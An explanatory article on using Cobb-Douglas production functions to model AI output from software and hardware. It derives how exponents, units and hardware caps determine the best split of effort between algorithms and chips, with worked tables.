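# Cobb-Douglas models of AI output: how the exponents on software and hardware decide where extra effort pays

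## Software, hardware and AI output in one equation

A Cobb-Douglas function models the output of a process by raising each input to a constant power and multiplying the results. Economists have mostly used it to work out how much labour and capital each contribute to what a farm, an industry or a country produces. Some researchers who study AI progress now apply it to AI, with software and hardware as the inputs and the work that AI systems can do as the output. The powers, or exponents, help to show whether extra effort would raise AI output more if it went into better algorithms or into more and better chips.

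Suppose a kitchen's output of pizzas per hour equals 10 times the square root of the number of cooks times the square root of the number of ovens. (A square root is an exponent of 0.5.) Four cooks with four ovens make 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 pizzas an hour. If the owner hires twelve more cooks but buys no ovens, output rises to 10 × 4 × 2 = 80. Quadrupling the number of cooks only doubles output, because the cooks now queue for the ovens. Raising the number of ovens to sixteen as well would bring output to 160. With no ovens, the kitchen makes nothing, however many cooks it employs.

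### The equation and its symbols

For AI, the same form reads:

Y = B · S^α · H^β

- Y is AI output, the amount of useful work that AI systems can do.
- S is software: how much AI output the algorithms and training methods get from a given amount of computing.
- H is hardware, the computing available. It equals the number of chips (c) times the calculations per chip (h).
- α and β are the exponents on software and on hardware.
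- B is a scale constant.

The constant B makes the units match and includes the effect of any influence on output that the equation leaves out, so it stays constant only while those influences do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that speed up AI research, lists data as an input to AI capabilities alongside algorithms and computing power. The two-input equation has no separate term for data, so a shortage of good data would lower B.

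An exponent is an elasticity, meaning the percentage rise in output from a 1% rise in one input with the other inputs held fixed. If α is 0.7, software that is 1% better raises AI output by about 0.7%. For large changes the exponent applies as a power, so doubling S multiplies Y by 2^α, which is about 1.62 when α is 0.7 and about 1.23 when α is 0.3. The table gives the arithmetic for a few illustrative values, which are not estimates.

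| Exponent on the input | Output after doubling the input | Output after a tenfold rise in the input | Rise in the input needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | × 1.23 | × 2.0 | × 10.1 |
| 0.7 | × 1.62 | × 5.0 | × 2.7 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 10 | × 2 |

The last column shows how much of one input a developer needs to double output while the other input stays fixed. An input with an exponent of 0.7 must grow to a little under three times its original amount, and one with an exponent of 0.3 must grow to about ten times.

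The exponents also determine the rate at which one input can replace the other. If α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, a developer that loses half its hardware can keep output the same by improving its software by a factor of 2^(0.3/0.7), or about 1.35. The formula sets no limit on such trades. With the same exponents, software 7.2 times as good would make up for losing 99% of the hardware. Real AI systems may not allow this much substitution, since the exponents may not stay constant over so wide a range.

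### Diminishing returns and returns to scale

An exponent below 1 means diminishing returns to that input. With α = 0.7, hardware fixed, and output set to 1 when S is 1, raising S from 1 to 2 adds 0.62 to output, going from 2 to 3 adds 0.53, and going from 9 to 10 adds only 0.36. An input's marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of it, at its current level. In a Cobb-Douglas function, this always equals the exponent times the average output per unit of that input, as the textbook chapter *The Cobb-Douglas Production Function* shows, so the marginal product of software is αY/S. If α is below 1, it falls as S grows but never reaches zero. It rises as H grows, because Y does, so the same software improvement adds more output for a developer with more chips.

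Returns to scale describe how output changes when all inputs grow by the same factor, and they depend on the sum α + β. If the sum is 1, doubling software and hardware doubles output, which is called constant returns to scale. A sum above 1 gives increasing returns to scale, and a sum below 1 gives decreasing returns. A process can have diminishing returns to each input and increasing returns to scale at the same time. In the textbook chapter's example, the exponents are 0.6 and 0.8, so each additional unit of either input alone adds less output than the last, but doubling both inputs multiplies output by 2^1.4, or about 2.6.

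For factories, the exponents should add up to about 1, because doubling the workers and machines amounts to building a second, identical factory, which doubles output. This argument fails for software, since a second data centre can run the same software as the first. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) point out in *Hardware and Software*, a study of long-run economic growth, that digital software can be copied at almost no cost. (They use both words more broadly, counting human thinking as software and muscles and machines as hardware.) So if Y is the quantity of AI work, doubling the chips alone should roughly double it, which puts β near 1, and any positive α then takes the sum above 1. This reasoning is weaker if Y stands for how capable the best model is, because a second copy of a model is no more capable than the first.

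### Where the form came from, and why economists keep it

The formula is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who published it in 1928 in an article on labour and capital in the United States. In *Comments on the Cobb-Douglas Production Function*, Douglas (1967) recalled plotting the number of workers, the stock of fixed capital and physical output in American manufacturing from 1899 to 1922 on logarithmic paper. The output curve lay a quarter to a third of the way from the labour curve to the capital curve. He asked Cobb, a mathematician at Amherst College, for a function that could measure what each input contributed. Cobb suggested multiplying labour and capital, each raised to a power, with the two exponents adding up to 1. Their fit gave exponents of about 0.75 for labour and 0.25 for capital.

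J. H. von Thünen and Knut Wicksell had both found the Cobb-Douglas function long before Cobb and Douglas, according to Humphrey (1997) in *Algebraic Production Functions and Their Uses Before Cobb-Douglas*. Biddle (2012) argues in *Retrospectives* that Cobb and Douglas added a statistical procedure, using the function to estimate the relationship between inputs and output from data.

Logarithms made that procedure easy, and they are one reason why the form has lasted. Taking the logarithm of both sides turns multiplication into addition and exponents into ordinary multipliers. For AI output the result is:

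log Y = log B + α · log S + β · log H

This is the equation of a plane, and the exponents are its slopes. It also explains what Douglas saw on his chart. When the exponents are 0.75 and 0.25, the logarithm of output is a weighted average of the logarithms of labour and capital, so the output curve lies a quarter of the way from the labour curve to the capital curve. In the 1920s a clerk with a mechanical calculator could estimate these slopes, and the same simplicity appeals to anyone who has only a few years of AI data.

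Economists also like the form because each elasticity is a single number. In most other production functions, the percentage change in output from a 1% rise in an input depends on how much of each input is already in use. The Cobb-Douglas function makes the strong assumption that this percentage is constant, so if the form is right, an exponent estimated on small systems would apply unchanged to large ones.

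Another attraction of the Cobb-Douglas form is that it implies constant spending shares. In competitive markets, and with exponents that add up to 1, each input should earn a share of the value of output equal to its exponent. Douglas could check this against separate income figures, which put labour's share of the value added in manufacturing at 74.1% for 1909 to 1919, close to the 75% implied by the exponent. More generally, a firm that buys two inputs at given prices and gets the most output for its money spends a fixed fraction of its budget on each. If the price of chips halved, the firm would buy twice as many and spend the same amount on them.

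None of this persuaded Douglas's colleagues at first. He remembered a "very hostile reception" and two critics who thought the study belonged in the waste basket. David Durand, an economist at Cornell, later objected that Cobb and Douglas had assumed constant returns to scale when they should have tested for them. From 1938 Douglas estimated the two exponents separately and found that they still added up to nearly 1, at roughly 0.65 for labour and 0.35 for capital. Software and hardware have no such record of estimates, and because software is so easy to copy, there is little reason to expect the same sum. The AI equation therefore gives them separate exponents, α and β, with no rule linking the two.

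### Two levels, two sets of exponents

People writing about AI use this algebra in two places, and readers can easily misapply a number from one to the other.

At the output level, software and hardware combine to make AI output. The simplest published version comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, who call it the "software-hardware model". They are interested in AI as a substitute for human workers, so their measure of output is AI labour, and they write it as:

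AI labour = S · c · h

Here S is software, measured as algorithmic efficiency (roughly, how little computing a given result takes), c is the number of chips, and h is the number of calculations per chip. This is the equation Y = B·S^α·H^β with H = c·h and with α, β and B all equal to 1. Doubling any one of S, c and h doubles AI labour, with no diminishing returns, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight. The variables c and h are separate because companies accumulate chips by spending money, while better chips come from research.

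The exponents of 1 apply to AI labour, not to everything it helps produce. Davidson and his co-authors go on to suppose that AI takes over a fraction f of the tasks in some sector of the economy and people do the rest. They write the sector's effective labour as human labour to the power 1 − f times AI labour to the power f, so software, chip numbers and chip quality all have the exponent f. If f were 0.3, doubling software would double AI labour but multiply effective labour by only 1.23. An exponent on software therefore means little unless Y is defined. In this model, software and hardware have the same exponent whether Y is AI labour or effective labour.

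At the research level, the output is progress in software itself, and the inputs are the people and the computing that go into AI research. Researchers need computing to run experiments, and a developer with many chips and nobody to design experiments would learn little. One way to write the combination is:

research input = L^(1−κ) · E^κ

where L is the number of researchers, E is the computing they have for experiments, and κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the research compute exponent. With κ at 0.4, another illustrative value, doubling the computing for experiments multiplies the research input by 1.32, and doubling the researchers multiplies it by 1.52.

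Cunningham and colleagues explicitly separate the two levels. In their basic model of AI that improves AI, algorithmic efficiency and training compute determine AI capabilities, while researchers and AI systems improve algorithmic efficiency. A fuller version adds compute for experiments and for running the AI systems that do the research. They do not assume constant elasticities at either level, and at the research level they think it is "not obvious what this function looks like", since so little is known about how human and AI researchers differ.

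The output level gives the amount of AI output that the current software and chips produce at a given moment. At the research level, the research input determines how quickly software improves from its current state. Hardware appears at both levels. A chip that serves customers counts towards H. If the developer moves it to experiments, it counts towards E and raises output only later, through a higher S.

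If a research-level model has exponents of 0.4 on compute and 0.6 on researchers, those exponents describe the relative contributions of compute and researchers to improving software. They don't show that software matters more than hardware as a source of AI output. In the software-hardware model, software and hardware matter equally, whatever the value of κ.

Davidson and his co-authors built their equation to find out whether automated research would make growth accelerate, which is also the subject of the working paper that followed, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). A more everyday user of the model might be a laboratory, funder or government office deciding whether to put one more team of engineers, or one more million dollars, into algorithms or chips. The exponents give the value of a 1% improvement in each, but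 improving a large, mature input by 1% may take far more engineers or dollars than improving a small, neglected one by 1%. The exponents alone may therefore not show where the next unit of effort should go.

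## Finding which input gains more from a unit of effort

Where the next unit of effort should go depends on the exponents and on how much of each input the developer already has. At the output level, where software and hardware together make AI output, one ratio combines the two. The marginal product of software is αY/S, and by the same rule that of hardware is βY/H. Dividing one by the other cancels Y:

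marginal product of software ÷ marginal product of hardware = (α/β) · (H/S)

If (α/β) × (H/S) is above 1, one more unit of software adds more output than one more unit of hardware. The factor α/β favours the input with the larger exponent, and H/S favours the input in shorter supply.

Suppose a hypothetical developer with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3 has 100 units of effort, which could be engineer-years or millions of dollars, and puts 30 into software and 70 into hardware. Assume also that each unit of effort buys one unit of input, so that S = 30 and H = 70, though research effort rarely converts so neatly. Another unit of software would then add about (0.7/0.3) × (70/30) ≈ 5.4 times as much output as another unit of hardware.

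### One per cent, one unit or one dollar

People who ask which input "gains more" may have any of three comparisons in mind, and the answers can disagree.

A 1% increase in either input raises output by a percentage that depends only on that input's exponent, so this developer gains more from software whether it has 30 units of software or 30,000.

The gain from one more unit also depends on the current level of each input, because one unit is a larger proportional increase in a small input than in a large one. Going from 30 to 31 units of software is a 3.3% increase, which adds about 2.3% to output. Going from 70 to 71 units of hardware is a 1.4% increase, which adds about 0.4%. With 90 units of software and 10 of hardware, another unit of software would add about 0.8% and another unit of hardware about 3%, so hardware would be the better choice even though its exponent is less than half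 as large. One more unit of either input adds about the same amount to output when S/H = α/β, which here means seven units of software for every three of hardware.

The gain from an extra dollar also depends on prices. If a unit of software costs $8 and a unit of hardware costs $1, the developer with 30 units of software and 70 of hardware has $240 in software and $70 in hardware. A dollar buys only an eighth of a unit of software, so the ranking reverses and the extra dollar gains more when spent on hardware.

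| What the developer adds | Gain in output if it goes to software | Gain in output if it goes to hardware | What decides the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more of the input | 0.7% | 0.3% | the exponents |
| One more unit | 2.3% | 0.4% | each exponent divided by the current quantity |
| One more dollar, at $8 and $1 a unit | 0.29% | 0.43% | each exponent divided by current spending |

In the last row, the percentage gain from an extra dollar is the exponent divided by the dollars already in that input, times 100. This assumes that the next unit costs as much as replacing an existing one would today. The rule also works for hours of work.

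Bhattacharya (2001), in lecture notes for an economics course at Stanford, explains that a firm can cut its costs by using more labour and less capital if labour's marginal product divided by capital's is greater than the wage divided by the price of capital. For AI output, a developer should likewise shift money towards software whenever (α/β)·(H/S) is greater than the price of software divided by the price of hardware. In the example, the first ratio is 5.4 and the second is 8, so the money should go towards hardware.

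The same comparison applies to research, where researchers and compute combine to improve software. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models AI firms between 2014 and 2024 as choosing the cheapest mix of human labour and research compute for a given amount of research. It treats the amount of research, and the amount of compute used to train and serve models, as a separate problem. A firm that minimises cost this way gets the same gain from the last dollar spent on each input. If the research function were Cobb-Douglas with an exponent on compute of κ = 0.4, the firm would spend 40% of its research budget on compute and 60% on people, though what AI companies actually spend is an empirical question.

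### The best split of a fixed budget

Suppose now that the developer can move all its effort freely between the two inputs, and that a unit of effort again buys one unit of either. Let N be the total effort and s the share that goes to software, so that S = sN and H = (1−s)N. Substituting these into the output equation gives:

Y = B · N^(α+β) · s^α · (1−s)^β

Taking logarithms separates the size of the budget from its division:

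log Y = log B + (α+β)·log N + α·log s + β·log(1−s)

Only the last two terms depend on s. Their slope with respect to s is

α/s − β/(1−s)

which is roughly the percentage change in output when one percentage point of the budget moves from hardware to software. The term α/s is the gain from having more software, and β/(1−s) is the loss from having less hardware. Output rises as long as the gain is larger. The slope reaches zero when α(1−s) = βs, and solving for s gives the best share for software:

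s* = α/(α+β)

Output is highest when software gets a share s* = α/(α+β) of the effort and hardware gets the rest, β/(α+β). Output rises with software's share up to s* and falls after that, so s* is the only peak. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, the best split is 70% software and 30% hardware.

The developer starts with 30% of its budget on software and 70% on hardware, where the slope is 0.7/0.3 − 0.3/0.7, or about 1.9. Moving one percentage point of the budget to software adds about 1.9% to output. The table shows output across the whole range of splits, with output at the starting split set to 100.

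| Split (software/hardware) | Output | Shortfall from the best split | Effect of moving one more point to software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30/70 | 100 | 29% | +1.9% |
| 40/60 | 117 | 17% | +1.3% |
| 50/50 | 129 | 8% | +0.8% |
| 60/40 | 137 | 2% | +0.4% |
| 70/30 | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 136 | 3% | −0.6% |
| 90/10 | 120 | 14% | −2.2% |
| 99/1 | 64 | 54% | output falls to zero |

Moving the budget split from 30/70 to 70/30 raises output by about 40% on the same budget. The first ten points of the shift add 17 of those 40 percentage points, and the last ten add only 3.

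If software and hardware have different prices, s* still gives the best share of spending. In notes for a price theory course, Maloney (2002) showed that an input's share of total cost is the same fraction, without requiring the exponents to add up to 1.

The rule also applies to other pairs of inputs. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applies it to two uses of hardware, training a model and running it for users (inference). Developers can often use more compute for one and less for the other while keeping the model's performance the same. In one example, using ten times as much compute for training lets a developer cut inference compute by a factor of 100. This is equivalent to the exponent for training being twice the exponent for inference, so the best split is two thirds of compute for training and one third for inference.

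Epoch AI then checks that answer with a total of 300 zettaFLOP (a zettaFLOP is 10^21 calculations). If the developer splits this evenly between training and inference, it can use about 26% more compute for training and 37% less for inference, and get the same performance with a total of about 283. If it starts with 200 for training and 100 for inference, the same percentage changes raise the total to about 315, and no other change that keeps performance the same brings it below 300.

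Epoch AI fixes performance and minimises cost, whereas the derivation above fixes the budget and maximises output. Both give the same shares. Epoch AI also points out that the trade-off only has to hold close to the split a developer chooses, so the exponents at the current split are enough to decide which way to move by a few points. The 40% gain from a 40-point move is a stronger claim, because it requires the exponents to stay the same from 30/70 to 70/30.

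### What the sum of the exponents changes

The best split depends only on the ratio of α to β. If both exponents double, to 1.4 and 0.6, the best split is still 70/30, but every gain and loss is larger. Moving one point from 30/70 toward 70/30 adds about 3.8%, and moving all the way adds about 97%, because doubling the exponents squares the original factor of about 1.40. If both exponents halve, the full move adds only about 18%.

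In a Cobb-Douglas function, the budget should be split between software and hardware even when returns are increasing, because the two inputs multiply each other. With exponents of 1.4 on software and 0.6 on hardware, each extra unit of software adds more than the last, but hardware should still get 30% of the budget.

AI may well have increasing returns. In *Train once, deploy many*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that doubling compute more than doubles output, because a developer can use the extra compute both to train models that run more efficiently and to run more copies of them. If that is right, a larger budget is worth more than it would be under constant returns, but the best way to split it between software and hardware is the same.

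In the software-hardware model of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, both exponents equal 1, so under the one-for-one assumption the best split of effort is 50/50. The best split is the same when the output is a sector's effective labour and both exponents equal f, the fraction of tasks that AI does. A 70/30 split would produce 16% less AI labour than the best split, or about 5% less effective labour if f is 0.3.

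*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) studies how a country should divide its scientists among industries. In its basic model, the best shares likewise do not depend on how many scientists the country has or how much knowledge each industry has already built up.

The best split of research effort depends on how knowledge spreads, because discoveries in one industry help researchers in others. A planner who cares about the distant future should put more scientists into fields that many others build on, such as semiconductors, than consumer spending on those products would suggest. The simple share rule for AI omits these spillovers, so if better chips also make software research easier, a developer with a long horizon should give hardware more than β/(α+β) of its effort.

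### The cost of a wrong split

The table shows that output changes little near the best split, 70/30. At 60/40, ten points away, the developer loses only about 2% of its output. This is because at 70/30 the gain from one more point of software exactly cancels the loss from one less point of hardware. Close to that split the two still nearly cancel, so moving a few points in either direction barely reduces output.

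The exact loss comes from subtracting log Y at the actual share s from log Y at the best share s*. The budget and B drop out, and since α = (α+β)·s* and β = (α+β)·(1−s*), the result is:

loss = (α+β) · [s*·ln(s*/s) + (1−s*)·ln((1−s*)/(1−s))]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is also in logarithms, so the developer gives up a fraction 1 − e^(−loss) of output. For a 60/40 split, the formula gives 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4), which is 0.108 − 0.086, or about 0.022, a shortfall of about 2.1%.

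For small errors, the loss grows with the square of the distance from s*. Being five points short of 70% on software lowers output by about 0.6%, ten points short by 2.1%, and twenty points short by 7.9%. Putting too much into software loses more than putting in too little, because it takes from hardware, the smaller input. At 90/10, the developer is twenty points over and loses 14%, since its hardware is a third of the optimal level.

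The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another. Liu and Ma obtain the same expression, with a different multiplier, for the loss from dividing scientists badly. Using patent and research data and a version that allows for knowledge from abroad, they estimated that moving from the 2010 allocation to the best one would have been worth as much to the United States as a permanent 8% rise in consumption.

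The formula also gives the waste as a share of the effort budget. Since output is proportional to N^(α+β), a developer with a 60/40 split gets the same output as one that wastes 2.1% of its effort and splits the rest optimally. At 30/70, the equivalent waste is about 29%. Both figures are the same for any α+β, provided the ratio of α to β is unchanged.

Flat peaks are common in other fields. Pannell (2006), in *Flat Earth Economics*, an article on agricultural decisions, points out that even large departures from the best choice often make little difference to the payoff. Decision-makers can therefore consider things the calculation leaves out. For a developer, a rough estimate of the exponents may be good enough. If it believed they were 0.6 and 0.4 when they were really 0.7 and 0.3, it would split its effort 60/40 and lose 2% of its output. If it had them the wrong way round, it would choose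 30/70 and lose 29%. Flatness also gives companies little incentive to correct small errors, so their spending may be an imprecise guide to the true exponents.

### Common mistakes in applying the rule

Effort should be split between software and hardware in proportion to their exponents, which here means 2.3 times as much effort on software as on hardware. The most damaging mistake is to put everything into software because α is greater than β, since a developer with no hardware has zero output. Even if α were ten times β, hardware should still get 1/11 of the effort, or about 9%.

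Another error is to look only at the exponents and ignore the current split. A developer with an 85/15 split between software and hardware might move another five points to software because it has the larger exponent. But the slope at that split is 0.7/0.85 − 0.3/0.15, or about −1.2, so each point moved reduces output by more than 1%. The same move would increase output for a developer at 50/50.

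A developer cannot always turn existing chips back into money or engineers, so new effort needs separate treatment. Suppose the developer already has 30 units of software and 70 of hardware in place and receives extra effort on top. The first 133 units of new effort should go to software, which brings S to 163, or 70 × 7/3. At that point another unit of either input adds the same amount to output, and each further unit of effort should be split 70/30. Putting the next unit of effort entirely into software can therefore be right even when putting the whole budget there would be a serious mistake.

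### When chips are in short supply

The share rule assumes that a developer can buy as much hardware as it wants at the going price. The rule still holds when that price is high. If the price of hardware doubled, a developer at the best split would lose about 19% of its output, but the best split of its spending would still be 70/30. If no more chips were available at any price, the effort meant for hardware would have to go elsewhere.

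H_max is the largest amount of hardware available in the period. If H_max is at least (1−s*)·N, the cap does not change the best split. If it is lower, the developer should get all the hardware it can and put the rest of its effort into software, so that S = N − H_max. The table shows the result for a budget of 100 units.

| Most hardware available | Best split (software/hardware) | Output compared with no cap | Software units worth giving up for one more unit of hardware |
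|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | 70/30 | the same | 1 |
| 20 | 80/20 | −3% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 90/10 | −14% | 3.9 |
| 5 | 95/5 | −28% | 8.1 |

The last column is the marginal product of hardware divided by that of software, (β/α)·(S/H). It is the value, in units of software, of getting one more unit of hardware despite the cap, for instance by renting computing from another company. With only 10 units of hardware available, the developer should be willing to give up nearly four units of software for one more.

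When hardware is capped, a high software share is weak evidence about the exponents. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, the best split between software and hardware would be 30/70 without a cap. If only 20 units of hardware were available, the best split would be 80/20, the same as for the developer with α = 0.7, because the remaining effort could only go into software.

A cap on hardware also makes the best split depend on the size of the budget. Suppose hardware stops at 30 units and the developer's effort doubles from 100 to 200. Software's share of effort rises from 70% to 85%, and output grows by a factor of 1.86, compared with 2 if hardware could also grow. As the budget grows, the developer approaches the case where hardware is fixed and output grows in proportion to S^α.

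Cunningham and colleagues start with this fixed-hardware case. Their simplest model of AI that improves AI holds compute constant while algorithms improve. They also write that power, capital or broader economic growth may limit how fast compute grows in future. In their account, algorithmic progress has historically depended on continued increases in compute, so a shortage of chips could also reduce how much each unit of effort improves software. The table above leaves out this effect, which would make its losses larger.

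Whether a cap applies also depends on the length of the period. Over a month, a developer is mostly limited to the chips it already has, so nearly all of that month's effort can reasonably go into software. Over several years, it can order chips and build data centres, and the 70/30 rule applies again. If it expects supply to improve soon, it may do better to save some money for hardware than to spend it all on software now. The one-period equation can't be used to compare these options, because it gives no value to unspent money.

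## Choosing the units for software, hardware and output

The 70/30 examples gave software an exponent of 0.7 and hardware an exponent of 0.3 without specifying how to measure either input. Estimating the exponents from data requires choosing units, and a different choice can change an exponent even if the technology is the same. At the output level, the most common way of measuring software makes the two exponents equal regardless of the data.

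### How a change of units changes an exponent

Some changes of units don't affect the exponents. If a developer counts chips in thousands, for example, only the scale constant B changes.

An exponent does change when the new measure is a power of the old one. For example, if the harvest from a square field is proportional to its area, the exponent on area is 1. The exponent on side length is then 2, because doubling the side quadruples the area and so the harvest.

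For software, let the new measure be S' = S^k. Then S = S'^(1/k), and the output equation becomes:

Y = B · S'^(α/k) · H^β

Measuring software by S^k instead of S changes the exponent on software from α to α/k. If α is 0.7, using the square root of S gives an exponent of 1.4, and using the square of S gives 0.35.

With these numbers, the share rule α/(α+β) would give software 82% or 54% of the budget, compared with 70% before. Both answers are wrong, because the rule assumes that each unit of effort adds one unit of input, which is no longer true in the new units. If S rises one for one with effort, doubling the effort multiplies the square root of S by only 1.41. The exponent on effort is then 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, and the best split is 70/30 again. An exponent is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how much effort it takes to raise the input, in the same units.

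The same problem arises in modelling AI systems that do AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the level of AI technology "has no natural units", so the data can determine the model's elasticities only up to a common scale factor. Tadepalli bases the conclusions on ratios of elasticities, in which this factor cancels.

### Effective compute and equal exponents

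Researchers usually measure software, S, by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method needs half as much compute to match an older model, S has doubled.

Anson Ho of Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), explains effective compute with a graph of capability against training compute. Better software shifts the line left, because each level of capability takes less compute. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, and effective compute is that gain multiplied by the physical training compute. If software becomes four times as efficient, a developer with 10,000 chips can train a model that would have taken 40,000 chips with the old software.

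This definition makes α equal to β. Let g(H) be the output that the old software, with S = 1, gets from an amount of compute H. Then:

Y = g(S·H)

α = d log Y / d log S = g′(S·H) · S·H / Y = d log Y / d log H = β

A 1% rise in either S or H raises the product S·H by 1%, so both have the same effect on output, whatever the shape of g. In the Cobb-Douglas case, g is a power function and the output equation becomes Y = B·(S·H)^β.

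If software is measured by the compute it saves, its exponent equals the exponent on hardware by definition, because a doubling of software means an improvement worth as much as a doubling of compute. Experiments can measure how capability responds to training compute, so Cunningham and colleagues use the same number for its response to software. Their method assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) disputes.

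With equal exponents, a developer needs to know what it costs to double each input. Suppose a company is planning a $1 billion training run. Another $1 billion of computing would double its effective compute, and so would software that halves the compute needed for each level of capability. The software is the better purchase if it costs less than $1 billion to develop. For a company planning a $10 million run, the same software would have to cost less than $10 million. This comparison understates the value of software the company can reuse in later runs.

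### Choosing a measure of output

The measure of output changes the size of both exponents but leaves their ratio alone. Suppose one researcher measures output as Y and another as Z = f(Y), where f is any function that rises when Y rises. By the chain rule:

d log Z / d log S = m·α and d log Z / d log H = m·β, where m = f′(Y) · Y / f(Y)

The factor m is the same for both inputs, so it cancels from α/β. The best split of a budget is the same for Y and Z, since the split that gives the highest Y also gives the highest Z. Unless f is a power function, m changes as output grows, so Z may not have constant exponents even if Y does.

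Test loss is a common measure of how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It falls as models improve, so researchers can use its inverse as output. Many experiments have found that performance rises as a power of training compute, a pattern known as a scaling law. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) collects exponents of about 0.05 to 0.15 from several such studies, and one of 0.6 from work on reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. The paper's own figure for AI research as a whole, 0.20, describes a different relationship.

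The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of compute adds roughly the same number of points, so the index behaves like a logarithm. To get a quantity that can have a constant exponent, Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e^ECI. They put the exponent on training compute at about 6.5, which means that doubling the compute adds about 4.5 points to the index and that one more point takes about 17% more compute.

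Task length is easier to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would take, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to Tadepalli, this length has doubled every four to seven months. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, from five times as much compute and three times better software, the exponent on effective compute would be about 0.4 to 0.8. This rough calculation attributes all the progress to effective compute.

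The table shows how the choice of output changes the apparent value of compute. The last two columns are arithmetic from the exponents.

| Measure of output | Exponent on compute | Output after doubling compute | Rise in compute needed to double output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in scaling laws, low estimate | 0.05 | × 1.04 | × 1 million |
| Performance in scaling laws, high estimate | 0.15 | × 1.11 | × 100 |
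| Performance in the reinforcement learning study | 0.6 | × 1.5 | × 3.2 |
| Task length, rough calculation | 0.4 to 0.8 | × 1.3 to 1.7 | × 2.4 to 5.7 |
| e^ECI | 6.5 | × 91 | × 1.11 |

Whether returns to compute are diminishing depends on how output is measured. Exponents of 0.05 and 6.5 both describe language models that improve with more compute, so the small one does not show that compute is nearly useless, nor the large one that AI has enormous increasing returns. Judging returns requires a measure of output that people value in proportion to its quantity, such as dollars or hours of work.

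Revenue is in dollars, but it also depends on prices and competition. If a price war halves a company's revenue while its models improve, revenue is not an increasing function of capability, and the rule about a common factor m doesn't apply. Revenue also leaves out most of the benefit to users. Cunningham and colleagues cite experiments in which people valued chatbots at substantially more than the companies earned from them.

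Test loss avoids those problems but is far removed from useful work. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity has improved over time in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and has proposed perplexity as a measure for pacing AI development. Perplexity is the exponential of test loss, so switching between them changes both exponents by the same factor.

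### When one measure of output is not enough

The ratio α/β is the same for every measure only if all the measures follow a single underlying capability. Recent results contradict that condition. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI in September 2026 but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If both versions followed a single capability, the two models would rank in the same order on each.

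AI ability is uneven within research as well. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into narrow capability, which helps AI systems improve algorithms, and broad capability, which raises economic output. Better software could raise narrow capability much more than broad capability, for example if AI systems lacked the data to learn practical work outside computing.

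Suppose narrow capability equals S·H and broad capability equals S^0.5·H, with exponents invented for illustration. If a unit of effort adds one unit to either input, the best split is 50% software and 50% hardware for narrow capability, but 33% and 67% for broad capability. A company that wants AI to speed up its research should then put a larger share of its effort into software than one that wants to sell AI to hospitals or law firms. The equal-exponents result still holds for narrow capability, which researchers used to measure S in this example. It fails for broad capability because an improvement that saves half the compute on algorithm research saves less than half on other work.

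Cunningham and colleagues call their clean division a "strong simplification". They expect rapid progress to extend to other tasks whose answers are easy to check, including much of mathematics and coding, and think it could eventually spread to the rest of the economy.

Measures can also diverge because benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's task lengths with OpenAI's data on its own research. From June to October 2026, the length of task that agents could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied. A slower trend alone would be consistent with one underlying capability and a smaller exponent for real work. Even then, the same software improvement would be worth less to a developer in real work than on the benchmark.

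### Counting chips, training and inference

The simplest measure of hardware is H = c·h, where c is the number of chips and h is their quality. Both then have the same exponent, so the choice between increasing one or the other depends only on their costs.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, and AI chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Together, these two rates imply that compute grows about 5.2-fold a year. In logarithms, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and cheaper computing for one quarter, though the figures cover different periods.

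Calculations per chip measure chip quality imperfectly, because a chip's usefulness also depends on its memory and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes an Epoch AI estimate of the capacity of all AI chips sold so far. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, that capacity grew 2.6-fold when measured in peak 8-bit operations, but 4.6-fold when measured by an index of how many requests from AI agents the chips could serve at once.

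By the rule for changing units, an exponent of 1 on peak operations would correspond to about 0.63 on the index, if the relationship over that year held generally. The index is a calculated capacity that ignores how well the software uses the chips. In a test with one model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the calculated figure.

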